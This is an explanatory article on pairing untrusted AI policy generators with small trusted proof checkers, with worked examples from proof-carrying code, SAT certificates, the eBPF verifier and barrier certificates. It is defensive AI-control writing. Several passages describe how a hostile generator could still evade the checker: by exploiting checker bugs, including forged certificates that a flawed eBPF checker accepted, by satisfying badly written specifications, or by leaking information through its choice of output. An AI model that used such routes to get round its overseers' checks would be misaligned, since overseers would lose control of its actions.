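# Untrusted policy generators and trusted proof checkers

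## What is the arrangement, and what does it promise?

Most people who use a computer's answer have to trust the program that produced it. Computer science has long had a way to avoid this. The program produces evidence that its answer is right, a second and much smaller program checks the evidence, and people act on the answer only if the smaller program accepts it. This interests AI safety researchers because the program producing the answers may be a powerful AI system whose workings nobody can inspect and whose aims nobody can vouch for.

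The untrusted system, called the *generator*, proposes a plan, a program, a proof, or a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The small trusted program, called the *checker*, accepts or rejects each proposal by testing it against a *specification*, a formal statement of the property that an accepted output must have. The generator may also submit a *certificate* with each proposal, which is data that lets the checker confirm the property without redoing the generator's work. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes the use that AI researchers have in mind. An agent's action arrives with a proof that it obeys an agreed rule, and the recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. The best-known predecessor is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its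 safety.

A specification for a policy usually concerns events in the world, such as a tank overflowing, and no program can test for those without a *world model*, a description of how actions change the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that would build AI systems around guarantees of this kind, defines policies, world models and specifications in general mathematical terms. A policy takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow, so that it can express ignorance as well as chance. A specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. In a yes-or-no specification, that number is always 0 or 1.

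### Why checking can be easier than finding

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) starts by asking whether every dot in a graph (a set of dots with lines between some of them) can be coloured red or green so that each line joins two different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user can't tell whether a bug produced the answer. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also supplies a colouring, and the checker goes through the lines once, comparing the colours at the two ends. If the answer is no, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so on an odd loop the starting dot would need to be both red and green. The checker confirms that the lines exist in the graph, that they form a closed loop, and that their number is odd.

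Anyone relying on this checker needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not the converse, that every graph without a colouring contains an odd loop. The converse guarantees that whenever a graph has no colouring, there is an odd loop for the generator to submit as proof.

In this puzzle the search is easy too, and the gain is mostly that the checker is simpler than the program it checks. In other problems, searching is much harder than checking. Suppose the task is to set 20 variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. There are more than a million possible settings (2 to the power 20), and each further variable doubles the number, yet testing one setting takes a single pass through the list. The certificate is the setting that works, without the failed attempts. When no setting works, the certificate is more complex because it has to prove that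 none exists. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that security analyses often rest on such negative answers ("no attack path exists"). In a well-designed format, each step of the proof names the earlier lines it uses, so the checker still does no searching. A checker for mathematics in general can also be small. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, compares the generator's work to finding a needle in a haystack and the checker's to confirming that it is a needle, and mentions a proof checker for the formal language Metamath that takes 350 lines of Python.

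Some true statements have no known short certificate. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of showing that two graphs differ by more than the names of their dots. Nobody knows a certificate for this that is easy to check in general, but a generator can convince a checker through conversation. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs, renames its dots at random, and asks the generator which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough generator can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 23 independent rounds is about one in eight million, which is the largest error that Shu and colleagues allow in their tests.

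### The promise

Let *y* be a proposed output and *w* the certificate that comes with it. The arrangement depends on two properties of the checker.

- *Soundness*: for every *y* and every *w*, if the checker accepts the pair (*y*, *w*), then *y* meets the specification.
- *Completeness*: for every *y* that meets the specification, there is some *w* with which the checker accepts it.

The promise requires only that the checker be sound. If it is, every output it accepts meets the specification, whether the generator is honest or hostile. This follows because anything a generator submits is some pair (*y*, *w*), and soundness covers all pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the generator's motives, training or intelligence, and it applies equally to an AI bent on sabotage and a program that prints random characters. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably safe systems* that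 people can validate proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", where an AGI is an AI with general abilities at or above human level.

The same asymmetry appears in the definitions that Shu and colleagues take from complexity theory, where the generator is called the prover. Completeness requires that *some* prover succeed on every true claim, and soundness requires that *no* prover succeed on a false one. Both allow a small probability of error. Neither property requires the generator to be right, and it is the checker's job to separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) argues against definitions that build correctness into completeness, because a realistic model may get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable answers to others.

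A checker is a program that runs on a machine, and its verdict means something only if many other things work correctly. Together these make up the *trusted base*. Philipp, who had AI agents write formally verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, publishes a list of what a user must still trust: the core of a proof assistant, compilers, part of a verification tool, the routines that read input files and print verdicts, and the human review of the specifications. The system also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware or the operating system. Even the simpler items on the list matter. In one test, Philipp swapped the commands that end a checker's run. The altered program still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. Philipp then extended the verification to cover the choice of verdict, though users must still trust the few lines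 that print it.

Even with a perfect trusted base, the arrangement promises only that accepted outputs meet the specification, which is less than the word "safe" suggests. If the specification omits a property, the verdict gives no information about whether an accepted output has it, and the output may also be useless.

The promise also doesn't cover how often the checker accepts. A checker that rejects everything is still sound. Philipp's system does not aim for completeness, since wrongly rejecting a good certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". The loss of coverage can be large in practice. Shu and colleagues set 100 tasks in which AI agents had to convince a checker of something true, and a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 62 of them on average. In eight of the 40 tasks that required a conversation with the checker, the model found the right method but still failed. The arrangement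 therefore needs a *fallback*, something for the system to do when a proposal fails or none arrives.

### Who looks after what

The narrowness is partly deliberate. It lets designers divide a problem into a task objective, which the generator pursues by any means available, and a safety constraint, which the checker enforces. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the division with a hot-water tank. The objective is to save energy, which suits a learning system because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The constraint is that the 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry. It is enforced by a shield, a checker that passes or blocks single actions instead of whole policies. The shield prevents the learner from opening the inlet valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must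 stay open for at least three seconds and may let in two litres a second, which could overflow the tank. Between that level and the low mark at which the shield itself opens the valve, the shield leaves the choice to the learner.

The division is useful when the constraint is simpler than the objective, as it often is. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that the model behind a shield can leave out every feature irrelevant to safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Exact methods can then handle the safety problem even when they could not find the best policy.

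Safety and good performance do not guarantee each other. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learner without a shield, in a simulated grid with lava in it, came to score reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout its training. A system can also be safe but perform poorly. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let language models draft the next few actions for a household battery. A trusted program checked each action against the battery's limits, a separate test screened out drafts that were safe but expensive, and a slower trusted solver took over whenever a draft failed. One model broke the limits in 98% of episodes when it controlled the battery directly, and in none when it worked through the checker. The researchers also built an adversary that knew the whole design and tried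 to cause violations. It caused none, but the system rejected its drafts at every step and fell back on the solver, so it gained none of the speed that the drafts were supposed to bring.

### A worked example

A simpler tank shows the whole arrangement at once. The level is *x*. At each step a controller chooses an inflow *u* between 0 and 1, while the households on the other end draw off an amount *d* between 0 and 0.5, which the controller cannot predict. The next level is

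*x* + *u* − *d*.

This formula, with the limits on *u* and *d*, is the world model. The specification is that the level always stays between 0 and 10. A generator proposes this policy: set *u* = 1 when *x* is at most 9, and *u* = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the level is now somewhere between 0 and 10. There are two cases.

1. *The level is at most 9.* The inflow is 1, so the next level is *x* + 1 − *d*. This is lowest when the tank is empty and the draw is at its largest: 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is highest when *x* is 9 and nobody draws any water: 9 + 1 − 0 = 10.
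2. *The level is above 9 and at most 10.* The inflow is 0, so the next level is *x* − *d*. This is more than 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, and at most 10.

Either way, the next level lies between 0 and 10. The same argument applies to every later step, so if the tank's level starts within that range, it never leaves.

The checker does not have to discover any of this, because a very short certificate can give it the range from 0 to 10 and the division into two cases. The checker confirms that the starting level is in the range, that the two cases together cover the range, and that the pump can deliver the policy's inflows. Then it uses four small sums to compute the lowest and highest next level in each case, and compares the results with 0 and 10. Checking these extremes is enough because the next level rises steadily with *x* and falls steadily with *d*. The result holds for all of the infinitely many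 levels in the range and for every possible sequence of draws.

If the generator moves the threshold from 9 to 9.5, by mistake or on purpose, the first case gives a highest next level of 9.5 + 1 − 0 = 10.5, and the checker rejects the policy. Ordinary testing might well have missed the fault. Tests run only at full demand, with *d* at 0.5, would never show an overflow, because the level then rises by only 0.5 a step and stops at 10.

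The proof is about the formula, and it applies to the tank only if the formula describes the tank correctly. If a pipe bursts and the true draw is 1.5, a tank at level 0.2 runs dry at the next step, even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for *n* steps should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

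The specification does not cover how full the tank should be or what pumping costs. The generator chose a policy that fills the tank and then holds it above 8.5, which may or may not be what the people paying for the electricity want. If the checker is sound, the generator cannot get an overflowing policy accepted. But it may still find an error in a checker that was thought to be sound, satisfy a badly written specification, choose among the outputs that pass, send information through that choice, or make use of failed attempts.

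## How did proof-carrying code and certificate checking work?

Proof-carrying code began as a way to protect operating systems. An operating system's core, its kernel, can read and overwrite everything in the computer's memory. (A proof assistant's kernel is a different thing.) Some programs run much faster if part of them runs inside the operating system's kernel. A packet filter, for example, examines each message arriving from the network and picks out the ones an application wants. Inside the kernel, it can discard the others before the computer spends time delivering them, but a faulty or hostile filter could do great damage there. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the application supply its machine code together with a proof that the code is safe. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

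### From safety policy to checked proof

The host, here the kernel, first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts:

- a procedure that reads a program and computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose proof guarantees that the program is safe
- the rules of inference that a proof may use
- a precondition, which states what will be true whenever the host starts the program.

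Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that tests every memory access and stops at a forbidden one. A program is safe if it would never cause such a stop. The real processor, a DEC Alpha, doesn't perform these tests. The proof shows that the program would always pass them, so it runs the same without them.

In their example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The host puts the address of the tag in a register, *r0*, and then runs the process's code. The precondition therefore states that the code may read at *r0* and at *r0* + 8, and that it may write at *r0* + 8 if the word at *r0* is not zero. A process that wants to add 1 to its data word sends six instructions,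 followed by a return to the host:

1. Put *r0* + 8, the address of the data word, in register *r1*.
2. Load the word at *r0* + 8, the data, into *r0*.
3. Load the word at *r1* − 8, the tag, into register *r2*.
4. Add 1 to *r0*.
5. If *r2* is zero, skip the next instruction.
6. Store *r0* at the address in *r1*.

The host computes the verification condition by working backwards from the end. Instruction 6 is safe if the program may write at *r1*. Instruction 5 weakens this requirement, because the write happens only if *r2* is not zero. Instruction 4 changes only *r0*, which the requirement does not mention, so nothing changes. Instruction 3 adds the requirement that the program may read at *r1* − 8, and replaces *r2* with the word stored there. Instruction 2 adds the requirement that it may read at *r0* + 8. Instruction 1 replaces *r1* with *r0* + 8 throughout. The result has three parts:

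- the program may read at *r0* + 8
- it may read at *r0* + 8 − 8
- if the word at *r0* + 8 − 8 is not zero, it may write at *r0* + 8.

The producer has to prove that the precondition implies all of this. The main step is to show that *r0* + 8 − 8 equals *r0*. After that, each part is already in the precondition. Because the processor's arithmetic wraps round at 2 to the power 64, the equation holds only if *r0* starts with a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees.

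Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the producer and the host both compute the condition. The producer has to prove it, and the host has to check that the proof establishes it. If the host accepted the producer's version of the condition, a hostile producer could attach a valid proof about a different program.

### Why tampering fails or does no harm

If someone deletes instruction 5, the program writes to the data word whatever the tag is. The host computes the condition from the code it received, so the third part becomes the unconditional claim that the program may write at *r0* + 8. The old proof is for a different formula, so the check fails. A new proof is impossible too, because the tag might be zero and the data word read-only.

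Suppose someone changes instruction 4 to add 2 instead of 1. The amount does not appear in the condition, so the condition stays the same and the old proof still fits. The host runs the altered program, which breaks no rule but gives the wrong number. If someone alters the proof instead, either the check fails or the altered proof is another valid proof of the same condition, in which case the code is as safe as before. Necula wrote that tampering is "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy". The reference to the safety policy matters because the policy protects the host and leaves the user responsible for whether the program does its job.

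A digital signature would be quicker to check than a proof, but it only establishes who sent the code, not whether the code is safe.

### The packet-filter experiments

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language. Under their safety policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards. It also could not change certain registers. The rule about jumps also ensures that every filter finishes.

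| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checker was about five pages of C, because Necula and Lee wrote the proofs in a notation where checking a proof amounts to checking that its parts have the right types.

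The established alternative was the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets filters written in a restricted language and tests their memory accesses as they run. BPF filters were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts the tests into the machine code. Because checking the proof took time at the start, the TCP filter became faster overall than BPF only after 1,200 packets, and faster than software fault isolation only after 28,000. These counts correspond to about one second and half a minute of traffic at the roughly 1,000 packets a second that the researchers counted on their network.

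Producing the proofs was the harder part. For these filters, a simple theorem prover took five to ten seconds when it needed no help, but it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is at least 0. A host can accept a proof that uses such a fact only if its own rules include that fact, and a false rule could lead it to accept unsafe code. Necula admits that he chose the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them.

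Loops were harder still. A proof about a loop needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round, like the range from 0 to 10 in the water-tank example. Somebody has to find the invariant, but the host doesn't have to trust it, because the proof must show that it holds when the loop starts, that each round preserves it, and that it makes the memory accesses safe. Necula and Lee wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The finished binary was 1,610 bytes long, took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, though this had not happened in their examples.

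Necula doubted that theorem proving of this kind would scale to programs of realistic size. He expected more from compilers that translate a program and its safety proof together. A program in a type-safe language already meets certain safety rules, and such a compiler would preserve the reasons when it produces machine code, so they wouldn't have to be rediscovered.

### Appel's smaller trusted base

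The procedure that computes the verification condition belongs to the trusted base, and it grew much larger than the proof checker. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that Cedilla Systems' implementation had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in this procedure can lead the host to check a valid proof of the wrong formula. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* cites a study that found an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java programs. At that rate, 23,000 lines would contain seven or eight such bugs.

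Appel removed the procedure. In his foundational version, the host describes the processor in logic, as a relation between the machine's state before an instruction and its state after. This description includes the safety policy. For example, if programs may read only addresses from 0 to 999, the definition of a load instruction requires the address to be in that range, so a load from any other address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer proves this directly about the numbers that make up the machine code.

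All the machinery in between still exists, but the host no longer has to trust it. Earlier systems had built-in rules about types, such as the rule that the address of a pair of integers leads to two integers, and people had checked on paper that the rules were sound. In Appel's system, each such rule is a lemma that the producer proves from the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic, sending the proof along with the rest. The host trusts only the logic and its checker, the description of the processor, and the safety policy.

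The description of a large part of the Sparc processor's instruction set took about 1,600 lines of logic. Any instruction it leaves out is treated as illegal. These omissions reduce completeness, which may inconvenience compiler writers, but they don't affect soundness because they cannot make an unsafe program pass. The checker in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* is a small C program that uses no libraries, so that people can examine even its machine code.

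Shrinking the trusted base moved work to the producer. By 2001, Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. It had also spent over a year stuck on programs that change the contents of existing data structures, and had only a tentative solution. This is a lot of work for a human producer, but it matters less if the producer is a machine that can write long proofs easily.

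### Certificates for answers

Often people want only the answer to a question and don't need to receive the program that found it. The graph-colouring program of McConnell and colleagues is an example, and it needs little extra work to produce its two-colouring or odd loop. It starts at any dot, colours it red, colours its neighbours green, colours their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on outwards. If it finds a line between two dots of the same colour, it goes back from each dot along the path it took to get there, until the two paths meet. These paths have an even number of lines in total because the dots have the same colour, so adding the line between the dots makes an odd loop.

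The idea is much older than computers. In a talk on the subject, Mehlhorn lists the extended form of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers as one of its forerunners. For 48 and 18, the method gives the answer 6 and the equation 6 = 3 × 18 − 1 × 48. To check the answer, a user confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide 3 × 18 − 1 × 48, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

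By Mehlhorn's account, he and his colleague Näher were the first to design a large software library on this principle. They adopted it in 1995 for LEDA, a collection of data structures and algorithms. Ordinary testing had failed to catch a bug in LEDA's routine for deciding whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines, and the bug went unnoticed through two years of heavy use.

### Refuting a formula line by line

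Programs called SAT solvers rely on certificates for much larger problems. They search for true-or-false settings, as in the earlier example with 20 variables. Each condition that a setting must meet, called a *clause*, is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. These four clauses use two variables, *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

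No setting makes all four true, and a certificate can show this in three more lines. Each line uses the *resolution* rule, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. The remaining alternatives from both clauses form a new clause that must also hold.

5. *x* (from lines 1 and 2). If *y* is false, line 1 requires *x*. If *y* is true, line 2 requires *x*.
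6. not *x* (from lines 3 and 4). If *y* is false, line 3 rules out *x*. If *y* is true, line 4 rules it out.
7. The empty clause (from lines 5 and 6). It has no alternatives left, so nothing can make it true.

For each new line, the checker finds the two earlier lines, confirms that they contain the variable with opposite signs, and compares what remains with the line in the certificate. It accepts if it reaches the empty clause. Any setting that satisfies the original clauses must also satisfy each added clause, and no setting satisfies the empty one, so the original clauses cannot all be satisfied.

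Researchers have used this method at an enormous scale on a problem about Pythagorean triples. These are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for deciding whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a complete triple. In the encoding, each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first part and false if it is in the second. Each triple then gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three variables to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that the division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

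Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, solved the problem in about two days on 800 processor cores. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They checked it and published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. No person could read even the compressed version, so confidence in the result depends on the checker.

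A checker can contain errors too. The next step was to prove the checker correct, which is practical because it is so much simpler than the solver. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes such a checker and a test of it on the Pythagorean result. The researchers first split the problem into a million cases and solved it again with a different solver, which produced 175 terabytes of proof. They then converted the proof to a more detailed format, which increased its size to 389 terabytes. The verified checker confirmed that the cases covered every possibility and that each one was impossible.

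In this test, checking the proof took longer than finding it. The solver used 508 days of processor time, the conversion 871 and the checker 2,608. The checker's advantage was its simplicity. It never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory and came with a proof of its own correctness. The bulky format helped keep it simple, because the converter, which nobody has to trust, had already done the lookups the checker would otherwise have needed. The check did not establish that the clauses correctly express the mathematical problem, so that remained an assumption.

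### The eBPF verifier

The packet filters that Necula and Lee set out to beat have a successor in Linux called eBPF (extended BPF), which lets people load small programs into the running kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before a program runs, the *eBPF verifier* must establish that it accesses memory safely and finishes on every input. The verifier is in everyday use as a checker of untrusted programs, but unlike the checkers above, it receives no certificate. It has to derive the program's safety from its code alone, within strict limits on time and memory.

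The verifier has become complicated as a result, and its errors have caused security flaws. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, cite bugs that could let malicious programs through, some of which were listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that the verifier's soundness had still received no comprehensive formal study by late 2024, and attributes this to the number of features and the pace of change between releases.

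Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years using automated proof methods to verify part of it, the code that tracks the possible values of a program's variables. They found that some of the code's operations were unsound on their own, but that a later step shared by all the operations corrected the errors. The code was therefore right as a whole, but a programmer who reused one of the unsound operations elsewhere could have introduced a security hole without noticing. Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, instead limited the harm from such errors while the program runs. Their prototype slowed programs by 1.2% on average and reduced the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5.

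The verifier also rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *n* bytes, where *n* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *n* and takes up at most 800 − *n* bytes, so it can't go past the end of the buffer. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting position and length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It therefore concludes that the second write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

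Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2021 to move most of the verifier's work out of the kernel. Applications would supply proofs of safety in the logic of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the kernel would only check them. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs turned out to be very large and that the project ended.

*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a set of changes submitted to the Linux developers for comment, requires much less, because it keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. The kernel writes a formula that would be true if the program reached that point and the safety condition failed there. It sends the formula to *user space*, the part of the system outside the kernel, where a large solver tries to prove that the formula can never be true. If the solver succeeds, the kernel checks the proof and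 the verifier continues. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. Its central step is that *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800.

The host writes the formula, as in Necula and Lee's design, and the generator refutes it, as SAT solvers do. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, which contains more than 500,000 lines of code. The checker contains about 5,000. In Sun's tests, the new system accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

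### Thirteen bugs in a small checker

The checker's five thousand lines were few by the standards of an operating system, but Cai and colleagues discovered 13 bugs when they tried to describe it in formal logic. Some of its algebraic rules were false. For certain kinds of step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. Other errors made the kernel access memory out of bounds. The researchers forged certificates that the checker accepted, so an attacker could have loaded unsafe programs.

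Sun had tested the checker with proofs from a real solver, but such tests are poor at revealing soundness errors. A solver that works correctly produces only valid steps, so even a checker that accepts everything would pass. To find a missing check, someone has to submit a certificate with an error that the check would have caught, or try to prove the checker sound and see where the proof fails.

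Cai and colleagues built a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the kernel's formula can never be true. They also proved that Keel never misuses memory, whatever data it receives, and that its time and memory use stay within a limit proportional to the size of the input, so a hostile generator cannot tie up the kernel with an especially awkward proof. Keel rejected the forgeries and accepted every genuine certificate in their collection that the old checker accepted, along with 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall.

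Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon did much of the work of developing the checker and the proofs of its correctness, under the researchers' direction. Lean checks all the proofs, so the researchers do not rely on either AI system for the proofs' validity. The trusted base still includes the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula, the formal descriptions of the programming language and of the kernel's own functions, and the compiler.

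### What these systems assumed about producers and properties

These systems were designed for different threats. Certifying algorithms protect against accidents. McConnell and colleagues define a certificate as evidence that a bug has not compromised the answer, and users of SAT solvers likewise worry about programming errors, not deliberate deception. Proof-carrying code and eBPF are also designed to handle malicious code, but from an ordinary attacker who must find a hole in the checker by hand. A sound checker protects equally well against all of these. If the checker is only believed to be sound, its protection depends heavily on how hard the generator searches for any errors that remain in it.

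The hosts were also little affected by what else the accepted programs did. An application that supplied a useless packet filter received the wrong packets itself, so it had a strong incentive to supply a good one. But someone who asks an AI system for a plan bears the consequences of whatever the specification left out.

Finally, the properties were easy to state. The colouring rule fits in one sentence, and the policy for packet filters had four rules about memory, jumps and registers. The host only had to describe a processor, which was designed to follow exact rules. But the properties become hard to state as a system grows. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) presents a prototype that would move the search for proofs out of the Linux kernel more completely, and names the safety policy as a central design problem. The policy has to cover every instruction, every kernel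 function that a program may call and every resource that the kernel manages, and it has to keep up as Linux changes. Fink asks the Linux developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy.

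## How can a policy come with a proof?

A packet filter finishes almost at once, but a policy that steers a vehicle or runs a power station keeps acting until someone switches it off, and each action changes the situation for the next. A proof that such a policy is safe must cover every starting state, every disturbance that the world model allows, and every later moment. No checker can go through the possible histories one by one, because there are infinitely many and each may never end.

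Loop invariants deal with the same problem in proof-carrying code. For a policy, an *invariant* is a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every state in which the system may start
- it contains no unsafe state
- from any state in the set, the policy's next action leads to another state in the set, whatever the disturbance.

The system starts inside the set and no step takes it out, so it never becomes unsafe. In the water-tank example, the invariant happened to include every safe level.

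The invariant usually has to be smaller than the set of safe states, because from some safe states no policy can avoid reaching an unsafe one. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has not crashed yet, but no policy can prevent the crash, so an invariant must exclude that state. For a policy that always brakes, the states in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away form an invariant.

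### Barrier certificates

Control engineers usually describe an invariant with a function that gives each state a number. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines a *barrier certificate* as a function that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. There must also be a level in between such that one step from a state at or below it never leads above it. The states at or below that level then form an invariant. The checker only has to consider single steps. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* points out that nobody has to compute which states the system can reach.

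In principle, the method is complete. If a policy is safe, the function that assigns 0 to every reachable state and 1 to every other state is a barrier certificate. In practice, that function may be impossible to write down or check, so a safe policy can still lack a usable certificate.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a language model propose the policy and the certificate together. One of their test systems is a point moving in a plane, with coordinates *x* and *y*. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The policy can push the point along each axis with a strength of at most 1. The model proposed to push it back towards the origin with strengths *x*/(1 + *x*²) and *y*/(1 + *y*²). Its certificate was the function 1 − *x*² − *y*², which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative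 outside. (High values are the safe ones here.) Four statements then need proof:

1. The pushes never exceed 1. In fact they never exceed one half.
2. The starting region lies inside the circle, since 0.6 is less than 1.
3. The forbidden disc lies outside the circle. Its nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin.
4. Everywhere on the circle, the point is moving inwards.

SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories, proved the first three statements. They could not prove the fourth, partly because the equations of motion contain a cosine, which some solvers do not support. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean on its third attempt. On the circle, the pushes add at least 1 to the rate at which the certificate's value rises, the cosine term at least 0, and the remaining terms at least −0.7. The value therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3, so the point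 moves inwards.

The system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems. Only 63 succeeded on the first proposal, without any feedback from the checks. Of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43. Cao and colleagues accept a solver's result without further checking, so their trusted base includes several large solvers as well as Lean's small kernel.

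### Bounding the chance of failure

Some disturbances have no firm limit. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, even if only very rarely, no useful set of states is certain to contain the system, and a certificate can at best bound the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also count such a bound as a safety guarantee. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) showed how to obtain these bounds from a function of the state.

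The function *V* must never be negative, it must be at least some number λ on every unsafe state, and from every state its expected value after the next step must be no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of *V* divided by λ.

This holds because *V* behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. If she stops as soon as she has λ, her average holding after any number of rounds cannot exceed her starting money. If she reaches λ with probability *p*, those cases contribute at least *p* × λ to the average, and the other cases cannot reduce it because her money is never negative. So *p* × λ is at most her starting money. This limit is the same for any number of rounds, so it also applies to the chance of ever reaching λ. Probability theorists call this result Ville's inequality, and they call a process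 whose expected value never rises a *supermartingale*.

Suppose a boat is 3 metres from its dock, and there is a weir 10 metres from the dock. Each second, the policy brings the boat a metre closer to the dock with probability 2/3, and the current carries it a metre closer to the weir with probability 1/3. The trip ends at the dock. As a certificate, the generator offers *V* = 2 to the power *k*, where *k* is the distance from the dock in metres. One step halves *V* with probability 2/3 or doubles it with probability 1/3, so its expected value is

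(2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2) × *V* = *V*.

The value does not rise on average, so the certificate is valid. The value starts at 2³ = 8 and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at the weir. The chance of going over the weir is therefore at most 8/1,024, or about 0.78%. The exact chance is 7/1,023, or about 0.68%.

If a weaker engine succeeds with probability 0.6, the expected value of the same function rises by 10% a step, so the checker rejects the function. The generator can try 1.5 to the power *k* instead, which is valid and gives a bound of 5.9%. If the specification allows a failure rate of at most 1%, no certificate can prove that the policy meets it, because the true failure rate is about 4.2%.

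The bound also depends on the trip ending. If the boat kept drifting away from the dock and returning, *V* would rise on average each time it left. No other function would give a useful bound either, because over unlimited time the boat would be certain to go over the weir. Even a valid bound limits only how often failures happen, not which ones happen.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

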